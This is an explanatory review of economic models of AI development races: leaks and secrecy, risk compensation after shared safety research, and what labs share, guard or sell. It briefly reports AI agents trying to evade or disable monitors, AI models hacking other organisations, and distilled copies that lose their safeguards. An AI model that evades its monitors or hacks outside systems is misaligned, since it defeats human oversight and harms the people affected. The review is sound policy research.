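In an example using the values behind one of the paper's charts, an attempt with the level 1 version ends the race 14% of the time, by victory or by disaster. For a state at level 2, 13 of those 14 percentage points are victories and 1 is a disaster. For a state at level 1, 3 are victories and 11 are disasters. If the follower is at level 1 and its attempt ends the race, the follower's expected loss is 11/14, or about 0.79. If it waits while the leader tries, it will almost certainly lose the race, and its expected loss is about e, the level of enmity. So the follower makes the attempt if enmity is above roughly 0.79.

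If enmity is 0.7, the follower waits, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 7% whether the follower is behind or has caught up with the leader. If enmity is 0.9, the chance is about 41% while the follower is behind and 7% once it has caught up. At level 2, the former follower can use the same version with a disaster risk of 1% per attempt instead of 11%. It has a fair chance of winning that way, so it has less need to try anything riskier.

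Stafford and colleagues prove the general pattern for certain ranges of the other risks. The pattern depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the simpler technology ends the race. When that product is very small, neither state deploys anything until it has mastered the technology, so there is no risk. When it is moderate, the race is safer if one state is behind than if the two are level, because the follower waits. When it is large, the race is safer once the follower has caught up. They illustrate the role of enmity with a new American weapon, which Britain would probably not take risks to match but Russia might.

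They also found the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when the technology never becomes perfectly safe. With three states, one leader and two followers is safest if enmity or the simpler technology's effectiveness is fairly low, while a three-way tie is safest if both are high. In between, two leaders and one follower can be safest. Their analysis is limited because they assume knowledge grows at a fixed rate however hard a state tries, and where several equilibria exist, they report the one with the least risk.

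The model does not imply that a leader should let its capability research leak. Knowledge in the model covers both capability and safety, since a state that moves up a level can build a more powerful version and also use the old one more safely. A follower that steals an AI model's weights gains capability without that understanding, and the calming effect of catching up came largely from the understanding. The leak might also reach a state that was previously too weak to compete. Stafford and colleagues expect greater openness to be dangerous in that case, because it turns followers with no realistic chance into serious competitors. They add that a leader that expects its secrets to leak soon has a reason to use its advantage quickly and take more risk.

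### How people behave when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them to play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 more in that round, whatever the other player did.

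The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

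The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%, and a separate test of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs.

The clearest pattern was imitation. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80–90% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant when the analysis included each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p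 = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were slightly lower the further behind they were.

The design also makes it hard to say why players who were behind took risks. Everyone started level and advanced by fixed amounts, so a player could fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the opponent, and may then have chosen it to retaliate as much as to catch up. Since setbacks applied only to players who won or tied, someone who expected to lose could also choose Unsafe and collect the higher payments without risking a setback. Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, as expected when Unsafe is the faster option.

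The experiment therefore gives modest support to the idea that followers cut corners. It provides little evidence about the follower that worries Stafford and colleagues, one that starts with less knowledge. No knowledge passed between the players, so the results do not show whether a leak would have led the follower to cut fewer corners.

### Leaking news and leaking methods

The players in that experiment could see how far ahead or behind they were. Rivals in a real race often cannot, and may find out only from a leak. A research paper usually leaks both a method and news of what the lab has achieved with it. In the models, a leaked method changes the gap between the racers, while news of a lab's results changes only what they believe about the gap.

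In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, suppose two fully hostile teams compete with µ = 2. A team that knows only its own capability x takes precautions of x/2, so one with a capability of 1.6 takes precautions of 0.8. Suppose both teams then learn each other's capability. If the rival is at 0.6, the leader is a full point ahead and raises its precautions to 1, the maximum. If the rival is at 1.4, the lead is only 0.2 and the leader's precautions fall to 0.2. Learning each other's capability can therefore make the race safer or much more dangerous, but a leak of methods never makes it safer in this model. If half of the leader's advantage over the weaker rival leaked away, the leader's precautions would fall from 1 to 0.5.

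Luck also affects who wins in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, and a *decisiveness* parameter, m, sets how reliably the better performer wins. If one state's performance is 0.5 higher after accounting for both states' precautions, it wins 62% of the time at m = 1 and 99% of the time at m = 10. Armstrong and colleagues' rule is the extreme case in which m is infinite. News still has both effects, but when m is low, close rivals have less reason to respond by abandoning safety, because a small advantage no longer guarantees a win.

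*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), explains why secrecy about progress then becomes more dangerous than openness. As luck matters more, states that know where they stand raise their safety spending substantially unless they are close to their rival, while states that do not know remain willing to take risks. The draft also cites a 2019 model by Kostas Bimpikis and colleagues in which followers who did not know their rivals' progress worked harder than those who knew they were behind.

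The race for the atomic bomb shows how a leader can rush when it doesn't know how far its rival has got. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American preference for speed partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. Keeping American methods secret did not relieve the fear that drove the project. Better information about Germany might not have been enough, however. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's account that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became apparent that Germany would lose the war.

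### When secrecy helps and when it provokes

Secrecy about methods gives the leader the most room to be careful when the follower depends on copying. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, the time added by a small cut in diffusion is proportional to the difference between the follower's catch-up time and its lag. If the catch-up time is 12 months, a 10% cut in diffusion adds about 0.6 months when the lag is six months and about 0.4 when it is eight. A follower that advances entirely through its own research has a catch-up time equal to its lag, so secrecy adds nothing. For the extra time to help, the leader has to use it for safety research, and either the danger must end when the leader wins or the follower must become safer too.

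Secrecy is most likely to provoke a follower that is hostile, close enough for a gamble to succeed, and convinced that it will lose if it waits. Secrecy may also make a follower more hostile. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing discoveries as one way to reduce enmity and warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust. In their model, a leader that stops half of its lead from leaking doubles its precautions, and enmity would have to double to cancel the gain. In the example based on Stafford and colleagues, a rise in enmity from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the chance of disaster from 7% to 41%, because it makes gambling worthwhile for the follower.

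Stafford and colleagues discuss whether other countries might help the follower catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. They think it may be better to build trust between the rivals or to dissuade both from deploying the technology. In the example, the leader could instead keep its more powerful version secret and teach the hostile follower to use the simpler one as safely as the leader can. The chance of disaster would then fall from 41% back to about 7%. That follower was going to gamble anyway, but a more cautious one might deploy the technology only because it had become safer.

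## Can shared safety knowledge be cancelled out by greater risk-taking?

AI labs may respond to a shared safety result by taking more risk, much as a cyclist who puts on a helmet may ride faster. This response, called risk compensation, can reduce the benefit of the result. Unlike free-riding, it does not require a lab to spend less on safety. A lab could keep all its safety researchers and still take more risk by building a more powerful system or releasing one sooner. Risk compensation also differs from *moral hazard*, in which someone takes more risk because another party will bear the harm.

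### How a safety result can make disaster more likely

Suppose two labs are racing, and each must choose between a cautious system with a 5% risk of disaster and a bold one with a 30% risk. If they choose alike, each wins half the time. If only one chooses the bold system, it wins 60% of the time. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A lab gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that its system avoids disaster. One lab then publishes a safety result that halves both risks, to 2.5% and 15%.

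| | Cautious, before | Bold, before | Cautious, after | Bold, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the rival is cautious | 0.475 | 0.42 | 0.4875 | 0.51 |
| Payoff if the rival is bold | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.425 |

Before the safety result is shared, each lab gets a higher payoff from the cautious system whatever its rival does, so both choose it and the risk is 5%. Afterwards, the bold system gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. Both labs switch, the risk rises to 15%, and each lab's payoff falls from 0.475 to 0.425. If both stayed cautious, each would get 0.4875, but either could then get 0.51 by switching. The labs switch because the result cuts the bold system's risk by 15 percentage points and the cautious system's by only 2.5, while the bold system's advantage in the race stays the same.

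More safety research eventually reverses the increase in risk. The labs are already using the boldest system available, so a second halving lowers the risk to 7.5% and a third lowers it to 3.75%, which is below the starting point.

The effect depends on the size of the improvement. If the result cut both risks by less than 23%, the labs would stay cautious and the risk would fall slightly. Between 23% and 35%, a lab gains from being bold only if the other lab is bold too, so both may stay cautious or both may become bold. A cut of 36% to 83% would make disaster more likely than it was before the research, and a larger cut would make it less likely.

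Some of this harm would occur even if the lab kept its result secret. The lab would build the bold system at a 15% risk, while its rival, still facing the old risks, would stay cautious. The overall risk would be 11%, so discovery accounts for six points of the increase and sharing for the other four. After three halvings, sharing is the safer policy, with an overall risk of 3.75% if both labs have the results and 4.25% if only one does.

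### The safety-performance tradeoff

Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web app for exploring AI competition, describes a similar problem. In its scenario, a breakthrough lets developers align many AI systems (make them act according to human values) with little loss of performance, and every company learns the method. Several years later, the systems that companies release may be as dangerous as before.

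The group's explanation comes from the *safety-performance tradeoff model* of Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the model, a company can build a more capable system by accepting more risk, and a curve shows the best performance it can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough shifts the curve, so the company can reach the same performance more safely. But competition pushes companies to move along the new curve to higher performance and more risk.

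In a simplified version of the two-lab model with invented numbers, greater risk-taking can cancel the whole gain from shared safety knowledge. Suppose a system with performance p has a disaster risk of d × p, where d is the danger of each unit of performance. Two equal labs compete, and under the model's contest rule, raising performance by 1% raises a lab's chance of winning by 1%, from 50% to 50.5%. The same step lowers its chance of avoiding disaster by dp/(1 − dp) percent, also in relative terms. The lab stops raising performance when the gain and loss are equal, which happens when dp is one half, whatever the value of d.

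The risk is therefore 50% for any value of d. If shared research halves d from 0.1 to 0.05, both labs double their performance from 5 to 10 and are no safer. The 50% figure depends on how decisive the race is. Without the square in the contest rule, the risk would be one third, but it still would not change with d.

However, the labs may reach a *performance boundary*, beyond which further gains are prohibitively expensive. Suppose the boundary is at 10. If research halves d again, to 0.025, each lab would like to raise performance to 20 but cannot, so the risk falls to 25%. Each further halving of d also halves the risk.

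Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may help most when companies are not safety-conscious, because such companies are likely to be at the boundary already, with no room to become less cautious. Somewhat cautious companies still have that room. The group adds that safety research might push the boundary outwards, which would bring back some risk compensation, though probably less than when companies are far from the boundary.

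In this model, a safety improvement can raise the total risk, as in the two-system example, but Modeling Cooperation calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins. If the first condition fails, and the shared result halves the risk of the cautious system but does nothing for the bold one, both labs stay cautious and the risk falls from 5% to 2.5%. The example also offers only two systems, so the labs have to make a large jump in performance. Labs that can raise performance gradually, as in the simplified version above, take only enough extra risk to cancel the safety gain.

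### Why safety gains are more reliable between enemies

Stafford and colleagues model a race between two states and find that a safety improvement can raise total risk, depending partly on the level of enmity. The improvement applies to both states, as if they shared the research completely. In two of the paper's charts, the risk of attempting to use the most powerful version of the technology a state can build varies, while the risk of using the version one level below stays at 5%.

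The table uses the values behind those charts. It shows the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster if one state starts ahead.

| Risk of one attempt with the most powerful version | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.3 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

When enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version is very dangerous, neither state deploys anything while one is behind. If the follower catches up, both use the weaker version. Once the risk of an attempt falls below about 20%, states that are level start using their most powerful version. Below about 17%, both states use it from the beginning. Each switch raises the overall risk sharply, and even cutting the risk of an attempt to 6% leaves the race more dangerous than it was at 25%.

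States with enmity of 0.6 already use their most powerful versions at 25%, because losing is so bad for them. They have no way to respond by taking more risk, so every improvement in the table makes them safer. This does not make enmity desirable, because Stafford and colleagues find that lower enmity never raises the overall risk, and the second column is never above the third.

The two-lab example gives a similar result if each lab values its rival's safe victory half as much as its own (e = 0.5). Both labs stay cautious after the first halving, and the risk falls from 5% to 2.5%, but the second halving makes them bold and raises the risk to 7.5%. With full enmity, the labs are already bold before the second halving, so it cuts the risk from 15% to 7.5%.

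Stafford and colleagues prove that risk can rise in this way for evenly matched states, provided the weaker version is moderately effective and safe enough. For a race with a leader and a follower, they rely on numerical calculations over a wide range of values.

Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons. Major powers had held back from fielding them, partly out of fear that a machine would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by mistake. Partial progress on safety could persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough while substantial risks remained. They therefore suggest that researchers sometimes delay sharing results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. But in their model, sharing safety research is the better choice when hostile states would deploy their most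 powerful weapons anyway.

### Racing labs that keep most of the gain

In Gan's model of three racing labs, better safety research always lowers the risk, but by less than it would if the labs did not speed up. Each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so the labs cannot free-ride by cutting it, and any lost benefit comes from faster development.

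The *safety yield* is the amount of safety knowledge that a month of research adds. All labs have the same yield, so raising it is like publishing a result that makes everyone's safety research more productive.

| Safety yield compared with baseline | Risk if labs kept 50% of computing power in capability research | Share labs actually choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
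| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

With a yield 25% above the baseline, the risk would fall by 12 percentage points if the labs did not react, but it falls by 9 because they speed up. Across the higher yields in the table, this reaction cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. At double the baseline yield, the share labs put into capability research reaches 95%, the most the model allows, so they cannot offset further gains by raising it.

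When the yield rises, each month of research removes a larger fraction of the cumulative hazard ahead, but there is less hazard to remove. At the yields in the table, the second effect is stronger, so a further month of delay removes less hazard. Labs therefore speed up until a further month again removes the 0.083 that racing labs require, or until they reach the limit.

Less productive safety research can also make labs race. When its yield is 25% below the baseline, labs put 95% of their computing power into capability research and the risk is 89%, because slowing down never adds enough safety to justify the delay. A safety result that got labs out of this situation would both slow them down and reduce the risk.

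Even without competition, labs would use part of a safety gain to arrive sooner. If a common rule set every lab's research share to maximise their joint payoff, a 25% higher yield would raise that share from 0.06% to 0.22%, but the risk would still fall from 5.8% to 4.9%. Coordinated labs also start from a much lower level of risk than competing labs.

Gan uses the same reasoning to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put all the remaining 75% into capability research. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also set their speed.

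In one respect, these figures probably understate how safe the labs would choose to be. Serving customers has no value in the model, so labs free to set their own safety share would move the computing power used for customers into safety. But they might also cut their safety share when a rival's research became available, and the model's fixed share rules that out.

### When faster safety progress encourages restraint

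Fudenberg and Koh's threshold model gives a more favourable result. In it, faster safety progress can lead racing firms to start pacing, which means advancing only as fast as the safety threshold. Faster safety progress reduces the speed advantage of racing, which makes racing less attractive. It also makes racing less dangerous, because a racing firm pulls away from the threshold more slowly, and this could make racing more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong as the second, as long as the risk does not grow at an increasing rate with distance beyond the threshold.

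Racing can still be an equilibrium if risk rises in proportion to that distance. With the earlier profit rates (α = 2 and β = 1) and a discount rate of 3, racing at g = 0.5 is an equilibrium if the risk rises by less than about 7.5 per unit of distance. This limit falls only to 4 as g approaches 1, so firms whose risk rises by 3 per unit may race no matter how fast safety advances.

Racing firms still become safer, because they are already developing at the model's maximum speed and cannot use the improvement to go faster. With a risk of 3 per unit of distance, the chance that two racing firms cause a disaster in the first unit of time falls from 53% at g = 0.5 to 14% at g = 0.9. The speed limit plays the same role as the performance boundary in the safety-performance tradeoff model.

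The encouraging result depends on safety research moving the threshold. Other research might make systems beyond the threshold less likely to cause a disaster without moving the threshold itself. In the earlier example with a constant risk λ beyond the threshold and g = 0.5, pacing was possible only if λ was at least 0.5, and racing only if λ was at most 1.

If λ is 1.2, the firms pace and there is no danger. If research halves it to 0.6, they may pace or race. If another result halves it again to 0.3, permanent pacing can no longer be an equilibrium, and racing firms face a 26% chance of disaster in each unit of time. The research has made unsafe systems less dangerous, but it has also led the firms to build them.

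The firms' expected profit is about 9% higher when they race at λ = 0.3 than when they pace. Firms that race because λ is low would therefore refuse an enforceable agreement to be cautious, whereas both labs in the two-system example lose from their own boldness and would welcome one. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits in a disaster, but note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

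### Which assumptions separate the models

The models differ most in which systems safety research makes safer. Research that protects systems only up to a certain level of capability gives labs a reason to stay below that level. Halving only the cautious system's risk has this effect, and so does a faster-rising threshold. Research that reduces the danger of the most aggressive option makes that option more tempting. Gan's safety yield reduces danger at every level of capability, so labs speed up, but they can do this only by spending more on research, which has diminishing returns.

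Labs can offset a safety improvement only if they also have room to take more risk. An improvement is safer to share when labs are already at a performance boundary, at maximum speed, or so hostile that they use their most powerful systems regardless. In the models, small improvements are most likely to backfire when labs are still holding something back out of fear, such as a dangerous system they have built but not released.

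It also matters whether labs can respond to each other's choices. Each lab in the two-system example chooses once, and the labs in Gan's model each choose a constant research share, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and change speed. If the labs in the example repeated the same race until a disaster occurred, each could threaten to answer a bold choice by being bold in every later race. After the first halving, this threat would keep both cautious if each valued the next race at more than about a fifth of the current one. The threat works only if a lab can see what its rival has done.

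### Do people take more risk when the danger is lower?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers a rough test of risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when each one is less dangerous. Players showed no sign of it. They chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk of a setback was 60% as when it was 90%, so the safer rules cut the average risk by about a third.

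Players with a maximum of 60% or 90% seemed less likely to choose Unsafe than those with a maximum of 10%, but the differences were not statistically significant from the second round onwards. The researchers also simulated a population in which players copy successful strategies. When success strongly influenced copying, always choosing Unsafe did best at 10%, a strategy that began with Unsafe and then responded to the opponent did best at 60%, and one that began with Safe did best at 90%. Risk compensation predicts this pattern, but the simulation matched the real players best when much of their behaviour was random.

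Each person played at only one level of risk, so nobody in the experiment saw the technology become safer. Labs that shared a safety breakthrough would know the danger had fallen, and each would know that its rival knew too.

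## What do AI developers share with rivals, what do they guard, and why?

In the models so far, the safety spillover rate σ and the capability spillover rate κ are fixed. Real labs partly choose these rates when they decide whether to publish a paper, let an outsider test a model or exchange information with a competitor.

### Reasons to give safety research away

A rival's accident can hurt every company in the industry. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other", as Cristian Trout recounts in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, because one careless operator could turn the public and regulators against them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, conducts research and collects good practice for every operator to use.

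AI labs may be in a similar position. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. The incidents widened support for a more cautious approach to AI, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

It is also hard to win customers by pointing at a rival's safety failure. A company can easily show its chatbot fixing code that a rival's chatbot could not. But if a rival's AI agent destroys a customer's files, the company cannot easily prove that its own agent never would, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on agents altogether. It is easier to compete on everyday behaviour, since anyone can compare how often two models refuse harmless requests.

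Sharing warnings could also prevent honest mistakes. Trout cites the *unilateralist's curse*, the problem that as more well-meaning actors each decide alone, it becomes more likely that one of them causes harm by mistake. If five labs each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them made that mistake.

A reputation for safety can attract staff. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation, according to The State of AI, a commentary site that drew on his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. He resigned in September and told the newspaper that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

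A lab that publishes first can also influence what everyone else has to do. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the general strategy a "race to the top". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he defended it in October 2026 by pointing out that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Rivals can copy a published policy much more easily than a four-month delay.

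Finally, outsiders can find faults that a lab has missed. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Other labs can check that claim on their unreleased models, which Anthropic cannot do.

### Reasons to keep it

Customers pay for reliable behaviour. Trout gives the example of *hallucination*, in which a model presents invented claims as fact. A firm that solved this problem would gain a substantial advantage, but would lose it by publishing the solution. Safety can also be part of a brand. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand, and warns that failures by AI agents could damage business customers' trust. The brand would be worth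 less if every competitor were equally safe.

Some safety information would help a rival copy a model. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it said that reading the model's raw reasoning might one day let people check whether the model was manipulating a user. But it hid that reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Competitors could have trained their own models on the text.

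Publishing a fault can embarrass the lab that found it or give evidence to someone who wants to sue. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the case began to expose bad practice on both sides. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did. The nuclear companies' shared reputation led them to exchange lessons in private, but it also led them to hide information from the public.

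### Willing to share but not to pay

A lab can be willing to publish its safety research and still do too little of it. Suppose there are three labs, and using a new safety test would be worth 3 to each because its own models would cause fewer accidents. Each lab also gains 1 for every rival that uses the test, because a rival's accident would damage the whole industry. If one lab writes and publishes the test and all three use it, each gains 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, for a total of 15.

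Once the test exists, the lab will publish it if it loses less than 2 in advantage by helping its two rivals. But the lab will pay to write the test only if the work costs less than 5. A test that costs between 5 and 15 would benefit the industry as a whole, but no lab would write it alone. Labs may also delay writing cheaper tests. If the test costs 4, a lab gains 1 by writing it and 5 by waiting for a rival to write it.

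These labs would do more safety research if customers paid for it or if the labs split the cost.

### When customers pay for safety

Nikita Tsoy's October 2026 model, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes a market in which one provider sells access to its AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer questions about bookings. If the system gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency, not the provider, bears the loss.

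The provider trains its system for safety first and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can add safety training of its own, using data from its own business, before the firms compete for customers. If the provider trains on n units of data and a firm on k units, the firm's level of safety is

N = k + n^ρ,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data transfers to the firm's particular task. The firm's losses from accidents are L/N^β, where L is the loss when N = 1 and β measures how quickly training reduces it.

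With invented values of L = 100 and β = 1, and each unit of data costing 1, the sum of the firm's accident losses and training costs is lowest at N = 10. The firm therefore trains until N reaches 10, whatever the provider has contributed.

The provider invests because a safer system saves the firms money, so the provider can charge them more. But the firms bargain, and the provider recovers only a fraction φ of what they save. Suppose there are eight firms paying flat subscription fees, with ρ = ½ and φ = ½. It would be cheapest for the industry if the provider contributed 4 of the 10 units of safety each firm wants, because its work helps all eight at once, but it contributes only 2. The firms make up the difference, so customers are just as safe, but training costs 67 in total instead of 63.

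If there are 64 firms and each still has the same losses at stake, the provider has much more to gain. It contributes 11.7, and the firms stop doing their own training. It would contribute 14.7 if it could recover everything the firms saved. The provider's weak bargaining position makes the products less safe only in this 64-firm case.

Competition gives the firms a reason to keep their safety data secret, because a firm earns more when accidents cost its competitors more. When two firms sell fairly similar products (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), giving a safety improvement to the competitor reduces a firm's profit by 40% of what the firm gains by using the improvement itself. Part of the gain from safety therefore comes from taking a competitor's customers, which is also why the firms do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit.

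Changing who is liable may have no effect. If a regulator transfers part of the existing losses from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody trains more. If the regulator instead adds new penalties, so that L rises from 100 to 144, the firms aim for a safety level of 12 rather than 10. This benefit shrinks, and can reverse, if the penalties fall mostly on accidents that training cannot prevent, because AI then becomes less profitable and everyone invests less.

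Tsoy considers smaller errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency would have little reason to pay a higher fee to reduce the chance of a worldwide disaster, since the disaster would harm the agency whether or not it was a customer.

### Making the labs pay together

For catastrophic risks, Trout proposes a law that would require the leading AI developers to buy insurance, preferably from one specialised insurer, which its policyholders could own (a *mutual*). The insurer would have a reason to spend part of the premiums on safety research, since fewer accidents would mean fewer claims. Each lab would in effect have to contribute to research that all of them could use. If the three labs in the earlier example each paid a third of the cost, they would all gain from any test that cost less than 15. A single insurer would also keep the savings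 from its research, whereas an insurer with competitors would lose some of them to its rivals.

Trout again cites nuclear power as the precedent. An American nuclear operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and INPO's inspections influence the premium.

The same history shows that insurance may not be enough. A conventional insurer already covered the operators when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Since 1975, the law had also required operators to help cover each other's largest losses, but only after an accident. The operators formed a mutual only after the disaster.

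Trout expects insurers to fund work on existing products, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents. He does not expect them to fund entirely new ways of building AI, which some researchers think are necessary. Commercial insurance can cover losses only up to about $20 billion, much less than the worst disasters experts warn about would cost. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but he says it did not fund the research.

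### What labs publish and what they withhold

The leading labs usually release a *system card* with each major model, describing the safety tests they ran and the results. They disclose much less about how they built the model. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing both competition and safety.

Labs also publish some of their methods for testing and monitoring. Kumari reports that in October 2026, OpenAI described how it tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors. A rival could use this to improve its own monitoring without learning how OpenAI trained the agents. But most safety testing takes place inside the companies, so outsiders often have to rely on what a lab chooses to disclose.

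Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025. Current and former researchers described a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. One said the company had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. Another person told the newspaper that DeepMind does not block papers on security vulnerabilities. If the researcher's account is correct, competition held back a safety finding as well as capability research.

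Anthropic trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Guarding models can slow development. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

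In its share prospectus, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to protect its weights and warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which quotes the prospectus, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either the original date or the new one.

On 9 November 2026, the French presidency announced that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", agreeing to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of their most advanced models. Non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Google and Meta had not signed by 12 November, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration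 on AI safety and security*. Rivals could learn from such a directory how advanced a lab's models are, but not how the lab built them.

### Sharing with a few

Labs can share safety work with selected organisations instead of publishing it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings that August. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could complete its tests. Both learned about faults in their own models without having to reveal their training methods.

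In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, review its internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An independent evaluator can check a lab without passing the lab's methods to a competitor, but competitors could still learn from METR's estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving.

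The main channel between labs is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using it to detect attempts to copy their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed this, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. Here, rivals share information to keep capability knowledge from developers outside the group.

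Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Some people in the industry fear it would become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who might have little say in the standards.

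The companies that signed the White House accord have also agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Arrangements like these make σ high between members and leave it low for everyone else. A small developer that could cause a disaster does not benefit from a safety finding that stays inside the Forum.

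### What spreads without permission

A developer can copy some of a model's abilities by *distillation*, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. This often costs much less than building an equally good model from scratch. OpenAI, which is not a neutral party, told the US Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was doing this to its models. US officials, who are not neutral either, have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an anonymous source quoted by Hindustan Times.

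American labs also warn that copies may lack the original model's safeguards, such as refusing to help someone create a deadly pathogen. A copier can leave the original's refusals out of the training data. Distillation would then spread capability without safety, the opposite of what the publish-and-secure policy aims for.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. Amodei estimates that American labs are usually no more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

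A short lag is only a rough sign of capability spillover, because a follower may stay close behind through its own research. In Gan's model, the same lag can come from heavy copying or from none, depending on how long the follower would need to catch a leader that stopped advancing, so the lag alone does not determine κ.

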